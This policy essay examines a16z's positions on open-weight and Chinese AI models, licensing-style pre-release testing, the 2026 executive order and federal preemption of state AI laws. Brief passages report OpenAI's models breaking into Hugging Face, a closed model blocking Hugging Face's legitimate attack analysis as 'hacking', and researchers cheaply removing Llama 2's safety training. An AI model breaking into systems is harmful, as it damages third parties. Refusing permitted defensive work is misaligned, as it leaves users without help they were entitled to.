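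That accusation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to join an industry letter defending open weights, which Andreessen Horowitz also signed. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, asked for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. Anthropic did not sign. According to Just Security, the company opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and it favoured safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

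A separate question was whether American open-weight models belonged in the voluntary testing programme that Trump had set up in June. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in early August that the administration had left them out. Just over a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include those that reached frontier level.

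The push for a ban failed. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Reuters reported that by November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan to require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they used Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support.

The firm's signature shows a16z's position, but McCune's own position on Chinese models is less clear, since the interview took place a year earlier. Startups build on Kimi, so his argument about competition is a reason to leave it available, but his argument about China is a reason to want them to use something else.

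### How widely people use Chinese models

Ramaswamy and Perault say that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The figure appears to come from Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, who told The Economist in August 2025 that a startup pitching to the firm with an open model had about an 80 percent chance of using a Chinese one. Casado later explained that only 20 to 30 percent of startups used open models at all, which would put the share of all startups using Chinese models at 16 to 24 percent. He was giving his impression of companies that sought money from a16z, not reporting a survey of developers.

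The firm's other figure is based on better data. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. A 2025 study by a16z and OpenRouter counted more than 100 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models process. Chinese open models grew from about 1 percent of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year. The peak is a share of OpenRouter's traffic, though Ramaswamy and Perault call it a share of "all AI usage". The count leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run open weights on their own machines. It also comes from an interested party, since a16z had invested in OpenRouter.

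The trend continued in August 2026, when eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter were open-weight and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. In October the top three were all Chinese, according to Reuters. Chinese models have spread, including in the United States, as McCune warned. Their low prices and good performance were enough for this to happen even though Washington never restricted American open-weight models.

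### How far open models lag

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, according to two estimates in Mozilla's September report. The research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap by comparing models on an index of general capabilities. Mozilla calculated a gap of 4.4 months from the evaluation group METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap between open and closed models varies by task. Mozilla found Kimi K3 roughly level with the best closed models at running tasks in a computer terminal, but 92 Elo points behind Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. A 92-point gap means the stronger model would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

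A delay of several months can be valuable. If a new closed model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain the software, so they can repair the flaws before attackers have an equivalent that nobody monitors. Publishing the weights at once would remove that head start. But restricting American developers could preserve it only until a Chinese company published an equally good model. In July Axios described powerful American alternatives to the Chinese models as "still limited at best". A ban on publishing American models weaker than Kimi K3 would deny attackers very little, because they can already download Kimi K3. The case for restriction is stronger for an American model more capable than anything China has published.

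### The danger that a release adds

Critics of open release object that it is permanent and that users can strip out the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Kimi K3 had few safeguards, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says this alarmed national security officials.

The firm responds with the idea of marginal risk, which Perault credits to Casado in the interview. On this view, policy should address only the danger a new technology adds to what people can already do. If the phone scammer can already choose among ten free voice-cloning programs, an eleventh of the same quality makes little difference. The government applied the same test in its 2024 report.

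A new open-weight model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available, but much more if the only equivalent is a closed model whose owner refuses dangerous requests and bans abusers. Comparing each release only with existing models can also miss a gradual increase in danger. Ten releases might each seem unalarming, but if each raised the number of people able to carry out an attack by 10%, the total would grow to 2.6 times its original size.

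The evidence on Kimi K3 mostly supports Casado. Axios reported that British and American government testers found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. An open model also helped the defenders after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Just Security, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

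### Whether American regulation caused China's lead

Ramaswamy and Perault argue that politicians' early suspicion of open models "likely cast a shadow" over their development and so helped China take the lead. McCune did not sign their paper, but he had made a similar link in general terms when he co-signed the warning about DeepSeek.

The timing is evidence against the claim. No American law against publishing weights has taken effect. Meta released its largest Llama model in July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Chinese models made most of their gains on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and endorsed open release. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some American developers, but Ramaswamy and Perault don't name any company that withheld its weights for that reason.

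Commercial motives are a simpler explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to their models, and would lose much of it if anyone could run a copy. Chinese companies have to win over foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China, and publishing the weights lets those customers run the models elsewhere. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate.

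Just Security notes that Chinese developers must also submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, and show that it meets the state's content controls, before offering it to the public there. This review covers the content of models' output, so it reveals little about the cost of safety testing, but it did not stop Chinese companies from taking the lead in open-weight models.

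## 2026: pre-release testing and what counts as a licence

McCune argues that requiring government approval, as China does, would cripple American AI, and his main evidence is nuclear power. In the 2025 interview with a16z, he said that US nuclear policy had produced "two, three new nuclear power plants in a 50 year period". He said that nobody intended this when the government set up its nuclear regulator, and that treating AI the same way would have prevented medical breakthroughs and handed victory to China.

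### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. Only two reactors ordered since then have started up, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, so McCune is right on that count. But the number of working reactors in the country rose from fewer than 60 in 1975 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished dozens they had ordered before 1975. The commission itself gave permission to build some of these, including three at Palo Verde in Arizona that opened between 1986 and 1988.

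Licensing also predated the slump. The Atomic Energy Commission had licensed commercial reactors since the 1950s, and utilities placed most of their orders under that system. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made it much more expensive to finance a plant that took a decade to build. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 orders, many of them before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

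Regulation did raise costs, particularly after the accident, when the commission demanded changes to half-built plants. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributed more than half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour, though safety rules may have made some of that supervision necessary. At Vogtle the licence took about four years, and construction took at least eleven more and cost over twice the original estimate.

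The comparison works better as a warning about delay. Closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, so a review as long as Vogtle's would make an American model obsolete before its release. A 30-day review would use up about a quarter of that lead.

### Four schemes under one name

McCune and Perault returned to licensing in their second joint interview, a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. a16z's podcast listing dates the interview to about 21 April 2026, six weeks before Trump's order on frontier models. They discussed four ways of checking a model before release.

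McCune described a new agency that would have to "bless" each model, and called it a Democratic idea that would probably not be in any bill likely to pass. Perault described a rule under which the government would publish a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and forbid the release of any frontier model that scored too low. The work might fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, or to its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Perault trusts CAISI to devise a workable test today but fears that a few large companies would come to shape it.

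McCune then raised the possibility that the ten largest labs would write the benchmarks themselves and a regulator would approve them. He compared this to the financial industry's self-regulatory organisations. One of these, FINRA, writes rules for American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Perault added the possibility of voluntary certification, in which a company that passed would gain some protection from lawsuits. He argued that if the protection is valuable and small firms find the checks harder to pass, those firms are put at a disadvantage even though participation is voluntary.

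| Scheme | Who made the case | Who sets the standard | What happens to a developer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency approval of each release | McCune | The agency | It cannot release the model |
| Required benchmark score | Perault | CAISI or NIST | It cannot release the model |
| Benchmarks by the ten largest labs | McCune | The labs, with a regulator's approval | McCune does not specify |
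| Voluntary certification | Perault | A certifying body or a benchmark | It can release the model but gets no liability protection |

### How testing could favour large companies

The fear behind all these objections is regulatory capture. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a compulsory test costs $500,000. That is 10 percent of the annual budget of a startup that spends $5 million, but 0.005 percent of the annual budget of a company that spends $10 billion.

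So far this is only McCune's earlier point about fixed costs, which would hold even if an impartial regulator had designed the test. Capture begins when the large company helps to choose the test. If a $50,000 test would work nearly as well, requiring the expensive one costs the startup an extra 9 percent of its budget and the large company an extra 0.0045 percent. The large company can therefore argue for the expensive test at little cost to itself, and may do so sincerely.

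The simplest reply is to exempt small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 whose requirements vary with the size of the developer. A firm with $5 million could not train a frontier model anyway. A $500,000 test would add about 0.3 percent to the $150 million that the lab in the earlier examples spends on training. Perault's wish for new companies at the frontier is therefore a weak reason to object to the price of a test, but a stronger reason to object to a long delay or to a standard that only the incumbents' models can meet.

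The government could also pay for the tests. Perault favours a similar approach, in which startups could use benchmarking resources at a reasonable cost, and McCune supports making CAISI permanent by law. But a free test can still measure the wrong things if large companies have chosen its criteria.

Perault would address that problem by having many benchmarks, so that no single one becomes a bottleneck. Companies would publish their scores, customers and government buyers would draw their own conclusions, and CAISI or NIST could report on which benchmarks were better. This is a reasonable way to inform buyers, but it would work poorly for setting a pass mark, because a developer free to choose its test will tend to choose the easiest. Credit rating agencies faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could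 choose among agencies. Published scores also do little to help people who are not customers, such as the swindled grandmother.

An industry-run body can be set up to give small firms a say. FINRA reserves board seats for them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rule changes. McCune does not discuss such safeguards.

### Whether "licensing" is the right word

A licence is ordinarily permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Agency approval and a required score both fit that definition, but the ten labs' benchmarks fit it only if passing them is compulsory. Voluntary certification does not fit, and Perault concedes that licensing is "probably not exactly the right term for it".

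Calling all four schemes licensing mostly blurs the choice between them, because their faults differ and need different remedies. A company that faces an agency's veto needs published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. None of these would help a startup that cannot afford certification, which needs a cheaper test or a subsidy. Perault defends the broad usage by saying he wants to be open about what he and McCune hear when people propose these schemes. The usage does usefully direct attention to a scheme's effects rather than its official name, and within weeks an officially voluntary programme began to look compulsory.

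### The June order and the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that alarmed the government. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain the procedure in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, beginning with "trusted partners" it chose with the government.

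The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for companies that don't take part, but Levi and colleagues warned that those companies might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. This arrangement is similar to the voluntary certification that Perault had criticised, but the reward is different.

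Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman wrote that the government had asked for this limit and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this sequence.

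The limit on GPT-5.6 therefore lasted about twelve days. It is unclear when the controls on Fable ended, but Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Critics on both left and right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

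The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that Congress had given the president no explicit authority for such a system. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center warned that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

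The argument is convincing about Fable and GPT-5.6. Anthropic withdrew its models under legal compulsion, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. But two cases do not show that every frontier release needs approval, and outsiders cannot check the rule while the framework is secret. In one respect the arrangement was worse for developers than the licences two senators proposed in 2023, because applicants for those licences would at least have known what they had to do.

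McCune appears to have made no public comment on the June order or the limits that followed. In April he praised Trump's leadership on AI. The definition of licensing he used that month covers a release that waits for the government's approval, but he has not publicly applied it to Fable or GPT-5.6. Masnick directs his criticism in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) at the firm's founders. He quotes Horowitz, who in 2024 praised Trump's "very simple" view that America had to beat China and argued that regulation should wait until something happened that needed it.

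### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. The lower a model's perplexity, the better it predicts text.

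Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

The plan resembles the one McCune described in April, in which the largest labs write the standard. A small company could ignore the limits until its model came near them, but would then have to meet terms its larger rivals had negotiated. The dispute about perplexity shows why the choice of measure matters. A company good at reinforcement learning could make its models much more capable while barely changing their perplexity scores, so a limit based on those scores would restrict it less than its competitors.

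### Federal rules for models, state rules for harm

McCune wants Congress to write the rules for models and the states to police harm. In the 2025 interview he said no technology could live under "a 50 state patchwork". By April 2026 Perault had counted roughly 1,500 AI bills in that year's state sessions, compared with more than 1,000 in 2025, about 200 of which had become law. He said a16z had once warned a portfolio company about a state bill that the company had not been following and that would essentially have put it out of business.

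McCune bases his division of labour on finance, where federal and state regulators both have a role. He asks whether anyone would abolish the federal agencies and let California set financial rules for the whole country. The example supports a federal framework, but it is also an example of licensing, because national banks cannot open without a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the agencies he names.

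Perault adds a constitutional argument. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, even if Congress has not acted. He expects some state AI laws to fail this test and wants judges to have better data on costs and benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. States that regulate AI models sold to their residents can cite that decision.

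Congress could settle the matter by preempting state law, and in May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. McCune blamed its supporters' poor organisation, opposition from the "doomer crowd", and a partisan budget process in which one or two Republican senators could block it. The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to the measure, which McCune later said "almost got done". A compromise had collapsed the night before when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, withdrew her support, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, then voted to remove it.

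McCune's statements about the moratorium became more favourable. In 2025 he said he was "not sure we would necessarily completely agree" with a ten-year ban on all state AI law, though he said reading the bill that way was a mistake. In April 2026 he said the moratorium "ultimately was the right thing to do", but described it as only a temporary reprieve. The statements are compatible, since his doubt was about a broader ban than the one in the bill.

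He was right that the bill left states some power. They could still have used an ordinary fraud law against the telephone swindler, but they could not have enforced an AI-specific law like Colorado's. Perault acknowledged that the moratorium went further than the firm's own position, which is that states may pass laws aimed specifically at harm done with AI.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans circulated new preemption language in November 2025. When that also failed, Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states. State laws stayed in force because a president cannot repeal them by order.

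The White House then asked Congress, in a legislative framework of 20 March 2026, to preempt unduly burdensome state AI laws but keep some generally applicable state laws and let states control their own use of AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). The framework advised against a new AI regulator. McCune welcomed it and said that Democrats wanted more detail and a safety framework like California's SB 53. He opposes such a safety framework because he doubts that safety reports protect anyone and thinks that they favour large companies. To win Democratic votes, he suggested adding a strong version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-standing bipartisan bill.

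Congress has since moved towards the kind of rules McCune opposes. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would replace the patchwork of state laws with national standards, as McCune wants, but those standards include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that they were drafting a bill to override state AI laws and make developers of the most advanced models design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Under the bill, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

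Five months earlier, McCune had listed pre-release approval among the Democratic ideas that would probably not survive in a bill. Now Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were discussing a power to block releases. The bill would give McCune the federal override he has sought since 2025, but only together with a government veto over new models. He has not said publicly whether he would accept that exchange.
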